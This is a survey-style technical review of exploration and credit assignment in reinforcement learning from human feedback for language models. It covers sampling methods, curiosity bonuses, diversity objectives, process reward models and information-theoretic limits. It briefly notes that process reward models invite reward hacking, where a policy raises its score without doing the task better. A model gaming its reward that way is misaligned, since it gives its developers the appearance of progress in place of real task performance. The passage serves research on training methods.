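Optimism can also be hard to compute, because the learner has to search for the most favourable policy that its data allow. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) replaces this search with random sampling. Its algorithm draws a reward function from a distribution centred on the current estimate and trains a policy for it. The draws and the resulting policies vary widely while data are scarce, and the draws vary less as labels accumulate. Each new policy is again compared with the previous one. The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is a strong assumption for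 text.

### Preferences that no single score can express

All these methods assume that each response has one underlying score. But a group of labellers may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. One alternative is to treat training as a game between two policies and look for a Nash equilibrium. Without a KL penalty, an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent.

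Passive sampling can fail in this setting too. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a standard method, iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), can need a number of samples exponential in 1/β. The learner has to find good responses and also the opponents that would beat its current policy.

Exploratory Nash preference optimization (ENPO) trains a separate explorer policy. The explorer generates responses where the existing preference pairs leave the most room for the current main policy to differ from some alternative. Each new pair compares a response from the explorer with one from an earlier version of the main policy. ENPO also adds a term that raises the probability of the main policy's own recent responses. This term keeps the main policy close to its last version and leaves exploration to the explorer, whereas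 XPO's term pushes the policy away from familiar responses.

ENPO removes the exponential dependence on 1/β, but the version proved to do so needs on the order of t³ samples in round t. For language models, Nan and colleagues use direct ENPO (DENPO), which replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation that takes little compute. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with a reward model choosing the preferred responses, and repeated each run three times. The table gives average win rates in percent.

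| Method | Step size | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 34.8 | 36.4 |
| XPO | – | 47.1 | 45.3 |
| INPO | Default | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| INPO | 8 × default | 30.2 | 17.7 |
| DENPO | Default | 52.0 | 50.7 |
| DENPO | 8 × default | 58.3 | 55.1 |

At the default step size, DENPO did no better than INPO. It did better at larger step sizes, where INPO's performance collapsed. The runs with the largest steps also used a quarter of the default KL weight, and the theory predicts that exploration helps most when that weight is low. But a term that holds the policy near its last version would also make large steps less harmful, and it is impossible to tell from these scores which explanation is right. XPO, which does explore, finished behind passive INPO at the default setting.

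### Choosing which responses to label

The largest reported saving in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been fine-tuned on examples but not with RLHF. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and summarization, and kept 1,000 more for the final evaluation.

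A simulator supplied the choices, using a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair of responses, it scored both, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and drew a choice at random with that probability. The same simulator measured success as the average probability of preferring the trained policy's response to the starting model's.

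The team compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Who writes the responses | When the policy changes | Which pair gets a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting model | After all labels are in | Two random samples |
| Periodic RLHF | The latest policy | Every 25,600 labels, retrained from the start | Two random samples |
| Online RLHF | The current policy | Every 64 labels | Two of 16 samples, at random |
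| Information-directed exploration | The current policy | Every 64 labels | The two of 16 samples with the most uncertain outcome |

Online training had a known problem. Earlier algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate avoids it, but Asghari and colleagues found that both cost performance. Their solution is a small constant, ε, which they call an "affirmative nudge". For a response Y paired with Y′, the update multiplies ∇ log π(Y | x) by

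p − ½ + ε

where p is the probability, according to the reward model, that Y beats Y′. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders. If p is 0.7 and ε were 0.05, the better response would get a weight of +0.25 and the worse one −0.15, instead of +0.20 and −0.20. The nudge therefore weakens the push against losing responses. Such pushes send probability to whatever response already dominates, which may be part of the reason the nudge helps. The policy's KL penalty also differs from the usual one, since it measures departure from a moving average of the policy's own recent parameters and not from a fixed reference policy.

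To estimate uncertainty, the team attached 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each network has a fixed random part and a part trained on the labels, so each gives its own estimate of the reward. These estimates converge where labels are plentiful, but the random parts keep them apart where labels are scarce.

For each prompt, the algorithm considers every pair among 16 responses and picks the one whose predicted choice varies most across the 100 versions. If half the versions predict a 90% chance for one response and the other half predict 10%, a label helps settle which half is right. The algorithm does not simply pick the pair closest to even odds, because when all versions agree on even odds, the outcome is a coin flip and the label teaches little. On a prompt that asked for the sentiment of a comment, the method chose "positive" against "Neutral."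 The pair with the least variation was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment."

Information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. Exploration accounts for only part of this more than tenfold saving, because the two algorithms also differ in how often they update and in their use of the nudge. Comparing information-directed exploration with online RLHF isolates the effect of exploration, since online RLHF also has frequent updates and the nudge but labels random pairs. Asghari and colleagues plot curves for all four algorithms, which show that online updating clearly improved on offline training and that choosing pairs by uncertainty improved on it further. They don't report how many labels each change saved on its own.

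The often-quoted 1,000-fold reduction in labels is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted curves of the form 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b), where n is the number of labels, to the win rates and extended them. On the extended curves, exploration with a million labels matches offline RLHF with a billion. A billion labels is 5,000 times more than the experiment had prompts for. Hou and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF gains little from much larger datasets, so offline RLHF might level off earlier than its fitted curve does, but nobody has tested either curve at that scale.

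The simulator also makes the task easier by generating choices with the same Bradley-Terry formula that the learner uses to fit its reward model. Human labellers may contradict themselves or change their standards, so a method that selects disputed pairs could select many on which people have no stable preference.

This method uses uncertainty only to choose which responses to label. The policy generates the 16 responses by ordinary sampling from the five most likely tokens at each position, and the policy update uses the reward model's best estimate with no bonus for uncertainty. A response that the policy produces once in 10,000 samples would almost never be among the 16. The method therefore reduces the number of labels needed for behaviour the policy can readily produce, but helps much less with behaviour it almost never produces. XPO is designed to help with such rare behaviour, but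 it has no separate reward model, and the methods without a reward model that Asghari and colleagues tried were not competitive with their own.

Every method that seeks information relies on an estimate of its own uncertainty. The 100 networks share one large language model, which their own training does not change. If that model represents two responses in nearly the same way, each of the 100 networks will give them similar scores, however different they are to a reader. The algorithm would then have no basis for requesting a label. Asghari and colleagues list uncertainty in the deeper layers of the reward model among their planned additions.

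### Rewarding novelty

Curiosity bonuses reward the policy for reaching situations that a small auxiliary network predicts badly, so they need no estimate of uncertainty about the reward. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) computes a bonus for each token. The network receives the chosen token and a numerical representation of the text so far, and predicts the representation of the text with the token added. The policy's reward is the usual one plus a small multiple of the prediction error. The network keeps learning during training, so it gets better at predicting continuations that the policy repeats, and their bonus fades.

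The policy earns the bonus only when it picks a token other than its most probable one, which happens for about 20% of tokens. Sun and colleagues tested the method on summarization and instruction following with four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Reward models trained on preference data provided the main reward, and for summarization the preference data came from human annotators.

The bonus made output more varied without lowering the average reward much. With Gemma-2B on summaries, the share of distinct word sequences among ten responses rose from 0.21 under ordinary RLHF to 0.28, and the average reward rose from 0.90 to 0.95. Across all the models and both tasks, the change in average reward ranged from −0.03 to +0.16. On MT-Bench, a separate conversation test scored by GPT-4 on a ten-point scale, all four models improved by between 0.1 and 0.5 points. The policies still generally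 produced less varied text than the fine-tuned models they started from.

A novelty bonus can reward worthless text. A summary that mentioned an irrelevant city would be hard to predict, so it would earn the bonus unless the reward model penalized it enough. Sun and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. Raising the share of tokens that could earn the bonus from 20% to 100% made Gemma-2B's summaries no more varied and lowered their average reward from 0.95 to 0.88.

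Novelty may be more useful in an agent's plans than in its tokens. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to save a note as a text file on a phone. The agent needed to open a menu beside the file name, but with ordinary sampling it tapped slightly different points on the name itself. More randomness in the taps would mostly have produced more taps on the name.

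Strategy-guided exploration has the policy write a short plan before each action. The policy samples plans at a higher temperature than actions, so plans vary while actions remain precise. During training, the prompt sometimes includes a plan that failed on an earlier attempt at the same task, with an instruction to criticize it and find another. At other times it includes a successful plan as inspiration. The only reward comes from an automatic check at the end of the task, with no novelty bonus.

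Szot and colleagues tested strategy-guided exploration on programming, phone control, software tools and simulated housework. On a set of hard programming problems, the starting model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. Strategy-guided exploration reached 73% on a single attempt, compared with 64% for the best competing method, so the policy had learned to solve problems that the starting model could not solve in practice. Single-attempt success also exceeded the starting model's success over many attempts in the housework tasks, but not in the other two settings. On tasks kept out of training, the method beat ordinary GRPO in all four settings, including by 29% to 22% in programming and 37% to 22% in phone control.

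The competing methods also wrote a plan first, so the gain came from the varied temperatures and the reflection on earlier attempts. One of these methods gave a bonus for token sequences that a network predicted badly, much like the curiosity bonus. This method made the policy's tokens more random but did worse than GRPO with no bonus.

The method needs a model that can already make useful plans. With a 600-million-parameter model, success stayed close to zero. Writing a plan before every action also slows the agent down. The method would need changes to work with human preferences. It treats a reward of zero as failure and then has the model write a new plan. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so a developer would have to decide which scores count as failures.

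### Scoring several responses together

The usual RLHF objective averages the scores of single responses, so it gives no credit for trying different approaches, but an objective that scores a set of responses together can. The simplest example is pass@k training, which rewards the policy if any of k attempts succeeds.

Suppose approach A solves 60% of problems of a certain kind, and approach B solves the other 40%. The policy's input does not indicate which approach will work, and the policy makes two attempts at each problem.

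| Policy | Average success of one attempt | Chance that at least one of two succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 60% |
| A or B with equal probability | 50% | 75% |

The average reward is highest when the model always uses A, so training on it would gradually eliminate B. The set reward is higher for the mixture, because half the time the two attempts use different approaches and one of them must succeed. The best mixture for two attempts uses A 60% of the time and succeeds in 76% of cases. A user who sees only one answer is worse off with either mixture than with A alone, so the set reward makes sense when someone can check several answers or when training needs to keep B available.

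Szot and colleagues point out that pass@k training still gives no signal if all k attempts fail. It preserves approaches that sometimes work but does not find ones the policy never tries. Finding those requires other help, such as a teacher that supplies easier problems first.

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, also reward attempts that have not succeeded yet. Their objective multiplies the average reward of a set by its diversity:

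f = (average reward of the set) × (diversity of the set)

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. In their grid-world experiments, where an agent moves through rooms to complete an instruction, diversity is the fraction of attempts that visit different sets of rooms, or 0 if they all visit the same rooms. So two successes by the same route score 0, while a success by one route and a failure by another score 0.5. All attempts in a set share one advantage, so the failed attempt becomes more likely along with the successful one. This keeps the agent trying a promising route until it learns to finish it, but it can also reinforce a route that never succeeds.

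Rewards came from the environment, not from preferences. An agent trained with the set objective succeeded in 63% of attempts at a task that required picking up objects, compared with 33% under ordinary PPO and 56% under the best alternative, which gave a bonus for rarely tried actions. That alternative did slightly better than the set objective in two of the five tasks.

Diversity-aware reinforcement learning (DARLING) rewards responses for diversity as well as quality. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to decide whether two responses mean essentially the same thing. A response's diversity is the fraction of the other responses in its group that differ from it, and its reward is the reward model's quality score multiplied by that fraction. For example, suppose a policy writes four jokes about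 programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". If those two each have a quality score of 0.9, each would receive a reward of 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. A different joke with a quality score of 0.7 would receive the full 0.7, which is more than either of them.

Unlike Hamid and colleagues, Li and colleagues give each response its own advantage, so a repetitive response gets no credit for the variety of the others in its group. They also drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it amplifies noise in reward-model scores. Multiplying a response's score by its diversity requires positive scores, because with negative scores it rewards repetition. For example, if two equally poor responses scored −1, a diversity of 2/3 would raise the repetitive one to −0.67, while a diversity of 1 would leave the distinctive one at −1.

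They trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The table shows the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, judged by GPT-4o, and the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

| Model | Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 31.9% | 5.3 |
| Llama 8B | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.1 |
| Llama 8B | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.5 |
| Llama 70B | None | 44.6% | 3.0 |
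| Llama 70B | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.3 |
| Llama 70B | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.3 |

GRPO improved quality but reduced variety, while DARLING improved both. Its higher win rates are some of the better evidence that exploration helps preference training find better responses as well as more varied ones. However, each method was trained only once, and a language model judged the responses. Li and colleagues also report that DARLING had a higher success rate than GRPO on competition mathematics with verifiable rewards, both on single attempts and across many.

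Set objectives require more computation because the learner needs several responses before it can score any of them. For DARLING the increase is modest, since GRPO already samples a group and the classifier has to compare at most 28 pairs among eight responses. Hamid and colleagues' algorithm needs much more sampling. It returns to selected points in the middle of an attempt and runs several new attempts from each, so that it can compare sets that began in the same situation. A simulated room or a half-written text can be reset this way, but in a live conversation the user would have to go back to an earlier turn and reply again to each new version.

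## Spreading one score over a whole response

After a policy samples a good response, it still has to learn which parts made it good. The reward model gives one score for the whole text, even though a thousand-token answer may score highly because of a single sentence. Training can credit every token equally or estimate what each part contributed, and this choice affects how many responses the policy must sample before it learns which parts matter.

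### Equal shares or a running forecast

REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO give every token the response's full advantage, so their gradient is the same whether we treat the whole response as one action or each token as a separate action. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, shows that the two views would lead to different gradients only if tokens earned their own rewards. The token-by-token gradient would then be less noisy, because it leaves out rewards that came before a token, which the token could not have influenced.

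PPO divides the credit with its value function, V(sₜ), a running forecast of the final score. Leaving the KL penalty aside, each token produces a forecast error

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where the reward rₜ is zero until the last token, and V is zero once the response has ended. Generalized advantage estimation, the usual companion of PPO, adds up the errors from token t onwards with shrinking weights:

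Aₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, a token's credit is the change in the forecast when the token appears. With λ = 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, and the credit is the final score minus the forecast just before the token.

Suppose a policy solves an equation in four steps, and the second step contains the key idea. Suppose also that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and that the value function is perfect.

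| Step | Chance of success, before and after | Equal shares | λ = 1 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40%, 40% | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 40%, 90% | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 90%, 90% | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 90%, 100% | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Equal shares of credit are right on average, even though they look unfair in a single response. Step 1 has no effect, so responses that contain it still succeed 40% of the time. Its credit is +0.6 when they succeed and −0.4 when they fail, which averages to zero. The false sentence about the sky reflecting the sea also gets the right credit on average, but it takes many answers, with and without the sentence, before the updates reliably make it less likely.

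Credit with λ = 0 avoids most of this noise but depends entirely on V's forecasts. If V wrongly rises after step 3, the policy learns to repeat step 3.

### What the noise costs

A simple model puts a number on the noise. Let the return be a sum of T independent contributions, R = X₁ + … + X_T, each with variance v. The covariance of one contribution with the return is v, because the others are independent of it. The correlation is therefore

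v / ( √v × √(Tv) ) = 1/√T

A correlation estimated from n episodes has a standard error of about 1/√n. For a correlation of 1/√T to be three standard errors above zero, n must be about 9T, which is 900 episodes for T = 100 contributions and 90,000 for T = 10,000. A perfect value function would remove this problem because its forecast would change at step t by exactly Xₜ minus the average of Xₜ, so the credit would rise and fall one for one with the contribution.

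The same episodes can be used to test all T contributions at once, so learning about every step does not multiply the number of episodes needed by T again. Steps that never affect the return add nothing to its variance. If only ten decisions in a 1,000-token answer matter, each correlates with the return at 0.32, and 90 episodes are enough to detect that correlation.

Real solutions seem to be closer to this sparse case. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) measured how each reasoning step changed a policy's chance of solving competition problems from the MATH dataset. Most steps changed it little or not at all. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, argues that equal credit works reasonably well within a single response because only a small number of decisions are critical.

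Irrelevant tokens add noise to the gradient even if they add none to the return. The gradient estimate is a sum of T terms, one per token, and as Jang points out, its variance contains T variances and T(T − 1)/2 covariances. The variance grows in proportion to T if the terms are uncorrelated, and to T² if they all vary together.

Adding up contributions also understates the difficulty of tasks in which one mistake causes failure. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and all must succeed, a policy completes 35% of ten-step tasks, 0.5% of 50-step tasks and 0.003% of 100-step tasks. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified model of such tasks and finds that, with a reward only at the end, the number of episodes per update must grow exponentially with the number of steps to keep the signal above the noise. With a reward for each correct step, or a curriculum that starts with short tasks and gradually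 lengthens them, the total number of samples needed grows only polynomially.

### At most one bit

The cost of a single score also shows up as a shortage of information. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, compares this with supervised learning, where the learner sees the correct answer and gains −log₂ p bits.

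| Chance of success | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 13.3 |

As a task gets harder, a demonstration teaches more and a pass-or-fail result teaches less.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI developer Thinking Machines, uses this argument to predict how few parameters need training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and adds to each the product of two thin matrices, training only those. At rank 1, the thinnest setting, Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters. The company trained it on roughly 10,000 MATH problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that gives at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of trainable parameters. Rank-1 training should therefore do as well as training all 8 billion parameters, and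 it did, within the noise of the experiment. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, received at most 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million episodes.

Toby Ord draws a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimates that pretraining offers a model about 3 bits of information per token for most of training. Reasoning models of the time wrote more than 10,000 tokens before an automatic check gave them a single pass or fail, so they received less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. He guesses that an agent task that takes a person an hour or two uses about a million tokens per attempt, which lowers the rate to less than one bit per million. Because of these ratios, he expects reinforcement learning to produce deep skill in the tasks it targets but much less of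 the unplanned breadth that came with pretraining.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn far less from either kind of training. Scores for partial success can carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board may be worth very little, however many bits it contains.

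A preference between two responses is also a yes-or-no answer, so it carries at most one bit, and it takes two responses to obtain. Disagreement among labellers lowers the figure. A label that is right 80% of the time carries only about 0.28 bits about which response is better. Rankings can carry more information. The InstructGPT labellers could supply up to 4.6 bits by ranking four responses and 18.5 by ranking nine. The 36 pairs in a ranking of nine hold fewer than 36 bits because many of them follow from others. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C.

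The policy learns from these labels through the reward model, which can score any number of new responses. Each score is a real number and may carry more than one bit, but all the scores together contain no more information about what people want than the labels and the reward model's pretraining supplied.

### Why so few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning on language models is much faster than the counting alone would lead us to expect, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge points out in a July 2026 blog post. It often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds or thousands of updates, and ten updates can bring a clear improvement.

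His explanation is that the few bits in a pass-or-fail result all concern success at the task. Pretraining, by contrast, rewards a model for predicting every word of a text. Most of those words have nothing to do with whether a particular proof is correct, so their gradients act as noise for learning the task.

The best evidence for this comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They shrank LoRA until they could train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by changing only 13 parameters (208 bits). Running GRPO on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems, with three passes and four attempts at each problem per pass, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on written solutions with the same 13 parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and supervised training 84%. Morris and colleagues offer much the same explanation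 as Millidge. Across repeated samples, features that help a response succeed are consistently associated with reward, while incidental features cancel out. Supervised training has no such signal to show which words in a written solution matter, so the model has to store all of them.

The result also suggests that the model had little to learn. The 90,000 attempts could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, yet storing only 208 bits of changes to the model was enough to raise accuracy by 15 percentage points. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and Llama models needed more parameters to reach the same accuracy.

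Millidge's other evidence is weaker. He observes that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, although fine-tuning uses every token. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is that the attempt succeeded. On the first update, this kind of fine-tuning has the same expected gradient, up to a constant factor, as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no baseline. Fine-tuning may do worse because it ignores failed attempts or reuses old attempts.

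Millidge accepts Ord and Patel's arithmetic. He argues that reinforcement learning can solve tasks where the required change is "relatively few bits away from the base", but could not teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore put increasing effort into "mid-training", in which a model practises predicting text that resembles the target behaviour. This raises the success rate before reinforcement learning starts and reduces how much the model still has to change. He adds that language model training has so far mostly avoided the need to explore, and that exploration in general remains far from solved.

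This is a large concession about distant skills. At a success rate of 0.01%, the 320,000 attempts in the MATH run would have produced about 32 successes and supplied about 470 bits instead of 320,000. The policy gradient depends on successes as well as bits, so rare behaviour is harder to learn both because the attempts supply little information and because few of them succeed. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether reinforcement learning can add abilities that the starting model lacks.

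### Scoring the steps

If one score per response is not enough, a developer can try to produce more. Zhang counts 21 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, whose main purpose is to divide credit within a single piece of reasoning.

The most direct approach is a process reward model, which scores each intermediate step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared such models with ones trained only on outcomes. A large process reward model labelled up to 200 solutions per problem in place of humans. Smaller models then learned from its labels for each step, its label for each whole solution, or a check of the final answer. When each model picked the best of 500 solutions, the one trained on steps did significantly better at every amount of training data. The model trained on final-answer checks did worst, partly because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

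Using step scores to pick a solution is easier than training on them, because training favors steps that score well even if they aren't useful. *ConsensusBench* (2026) lists three complaints about process reward models: they are expensive to train, often generalize poorly to unfamiliar steps, and invite reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better. Adding up the step scores causes some of these problems. Four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 total 2.8, and a harmless fifth step that scores 0.9 would raise the total to 3.7 without fixing the bad one. PURE, a method that Zhang reviews, instead values a solution by its worst remaining step, so adding harmless steps doesn't raise the value.

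A common automatic label for a step is the chance that a policy will succeed after taking it, which reinforcement learning calls a Q-value. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that training on Q-values can lead to the wrong policy, but training on the advantage, the change in expected reward from a step, always preserves the right one.

A three-step task illustrates the difference. The policy that supplies the labels chooses between two openings with equal probability. Opening A can lead to a full solution worth 1, but this policy completes it only 20% of the time and otherwise earns 0. Opening B always leads to a partial solution worth 0.5. The expected reward at the start is therefore 0.35.

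| Path | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, completed | 1 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.4 | −0.15 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.65 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.15 + 0 + 0 = 0.15 |

A policy trained to maximize Q-values would settle for B, because B gets credit at every step for being in a promising position. Advantages count each improvement only once and add up to the true reward minus 0.35, so they rank complete paths correctly.

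### Trying each step again

VinePPO estimates advantages without a value function or a process reward model. It uses the fact that a policy can continue a response from any point, given the text so far. At the start of each reasoning step in a sampled solution, the policy generates nine new continuations, and the fraction that end in a correct answer is the value of that position. The advantage of every token in a step is the value after the step minus the value before it. The continuations are used only to estimate these values, and the policy is not trained on them. The rest of the method is the same as PPO.

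Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this on two models already fine-tuned on examples, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both MATH and GSM8K, with a larger lead on the harder MATH problems. The extra continuations made each round of training take up to five times as long for the small model and up to twice as long for the large one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy with a ninth of the updates and a third of the time on the small model, and with 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.5 times less time on the large one.

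Because the PPO and VinePPO runs differed only in how they estimated value, the comparison isolates the effect of better credit assignment. To check the estimates, the team ran 256 continuations from each of many positions, which gave a near-exact value for each position. PPO's value function came within 0.05 of that value at most 65% of the time, against 70% to 90% for VinePPO. When picking the best of five sampled next steps, PPO's value function did little better than chance for most of training. Its estimates were less accurate towards the end of a solution, where texts vary more and resemble the training data less.

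This value function looked well trained by a standard measure, though, since it accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in returns. A model could achieve that by learning which problems are easy and which are hard, but that knowledge doesn't help choose the next step.

Nine continuations give only a rough estimate, typically off by about 17 percentage points when the chance of success is 50%. The estimates are still right on average, and accuracy improved as the number of continuations rose from one to three to nine. All these experiments checked final answers automatically. If a reward model replaced those checks, the procedure would reproduce any errors the model makes and would require scoring about 90 extra texts for a ten-step response.

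### Dividing the reward model's score

Other methods take the reward model's existing score and work out which tokens produced it, so they need no new labels or continuations. In *RED* (2024), a token's reward is the amount by which the score changes when the token appears:

r̃ₜ = r(x, y up to token t) − r(x, y up to token t − 1)

Suppose the reward model gives the prompt about the blue sky a score of 0.5 before any answer. The score rises to 2.0 after the comparison with waves, drops to 1.2 after the false sentence and ends at 2.5. The three passages receive rewards of +1.5, −0.8 and +1.3, so the false sentence gets a penalty even though the answer as a whole is good.

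These rewards add up to the final score minus the score for the bare prompt, so the best policy stays the same. The rewards from any token onwards add up to the final score minus the score for the text before that token. With λ = 1, the method therefore amounts to using the reward model's score for the unfinished text as the baseline. That score may be unreliable, because the reward model was trained on complete responses.

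*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) divides the score among tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each token influences the model's internal calculations. This requires almost no extra computation, but the weights don't show whether a token raised or lowered the score. If the reward model gives large weights to the false sentence because it is false, and the final score is positive, the sentence gets a large positive share.

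*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) avoids this by measuring each token's influence relative to a blank padding token, which can give a negative value. It then uses these values to divide a reasoning step's score among its tokens, so that the tokens most responsible for an error receive most of the penalty.

Removing one piece at a time gives misleading results when pieces overlap. If two sentences in an answer make the same essential point, deleting either one barely changes the score, so each gets little credit. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, solve this by averaging how much each piece adds to the score over every possible order of adding the pieces. If either sentence alone is worth 1 and both together are also worth 1, each contributes 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so each receives 0.5. Zhang describes a method called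 SCAR that applies this to segments of a response. An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of segments, which is 1,024 for ten segments and over a million for 20, so SCAR samples a fraction of them. Many of the subsets have gaps in the text, which again makes them unlike anything the reward model was trained to score.

Macro actions keep the single score but spread it over fewer actions. In *MA-RLHF*, Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024) group tokens into phrases or longer units and treat each unit as one action. PPO's advantage formula multiplies the final reward by λ for each action between that reward and the action being credited. With λ = 0.95 and 500 tokens, the reward's direct weight in the first token's advantage is less than a billionth, so that advantage depends almost entirely on the value function's forecasts. If five tokens make one action, there are 100 actions, and the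 weight is about 0.6%. Chai and colleagues report gains over token-level RLHF of up to 30% in summarization and programming, 18% in dialogue and 8% in question answering, with no extra computation. Each unit still gets only one advantage, so the method cannot distinguish good words from bad ones within a unit.

### The case for leaving the score whole

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that RLHF needs none of this. They reasoned that because people judge complete responses, it is natural to treat each complete response as a single action, and that PPO itself introduces the scores for partial text. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on summarization and dialogue, using reward models fitted to human preferences. The table gives the win rates, which are the percentage of the models' responses that GPT-4 preferred to those in the original datasets.

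| Method | Unit of credit | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | Response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | Response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with value function, λ = 1 | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The middle two rows make the fairest comparison, since they differ mainly in whether credit varies by token. Giving the whole response the same credit does slightly better. In a separate test, the reward fell steadily as λ decreased from 1 towards 0, so relying more on the value function's predictions made training worse. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the starting model. After pretraining and fine-tuning, only a few tokens are likely at any point, so the gradient is already fairly stable, and the value function's errors outweigh the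 reduction in noise.

PPO's poor result is weaker evidence. Its Llama dialogue responses averaged about 16 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO, which suggests that training had gone wrong in some way unrelated to credit. Also, none of the methods averaged much more than 100 tokens on that dataset, and the 1/√T model predicts that finer credit matters least for short responses.

These findings agree with those of Kazemnejad and colleagues, who also found that dropping PPO's value function did little harm. They attributed this to the function's poor predictions. Accurate predictions did help on longer solutions with several dependent steps. Even so, *ConsensusBench* describes the simpler method of training on outcomes alone as the dominant approach to reasoning in 2026, where responses are far longer than those in *Back to Basics*.

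### When totals reveal the parts

Theory offers another reason to expect less from step-by-step labels. Jia and colleagues consider a dataset of episodes with H steps, each with only a total reward. Their method looks for a reward function for single steps whose sums best match the recorded totals:

minimize Σ ( r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R )²

It then treats the fitted values as if someone had labelled every step. With n episodes and N candidate reward functions, the error in predicting the average reward of a new policy is at most about

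H^(3/2) × √( C log(N/δ) / n )

with probability 1 − δ. C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the data contain it. The number of episodes thus grows with a power of H and not exponentially, and Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are no harder to learn from than step labels, up to such powers. The power can still be expensive, since H³ is 1,000 for ten steps and a billion for 1,000.

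It is surprising that this works, because errors on single steps could cancel. A traveller who overestimates the first leg of a journey by ten minutes and underestimates the second by ten still gets the total right. But when many routes lead into and out of the same station, the totals are right for every combination only if all the routes in have the same error and all the routes out have the opposite error. The estimate for a new journey through that station will then also be right. The proof applies this reasoning at each state that appears often in the data.

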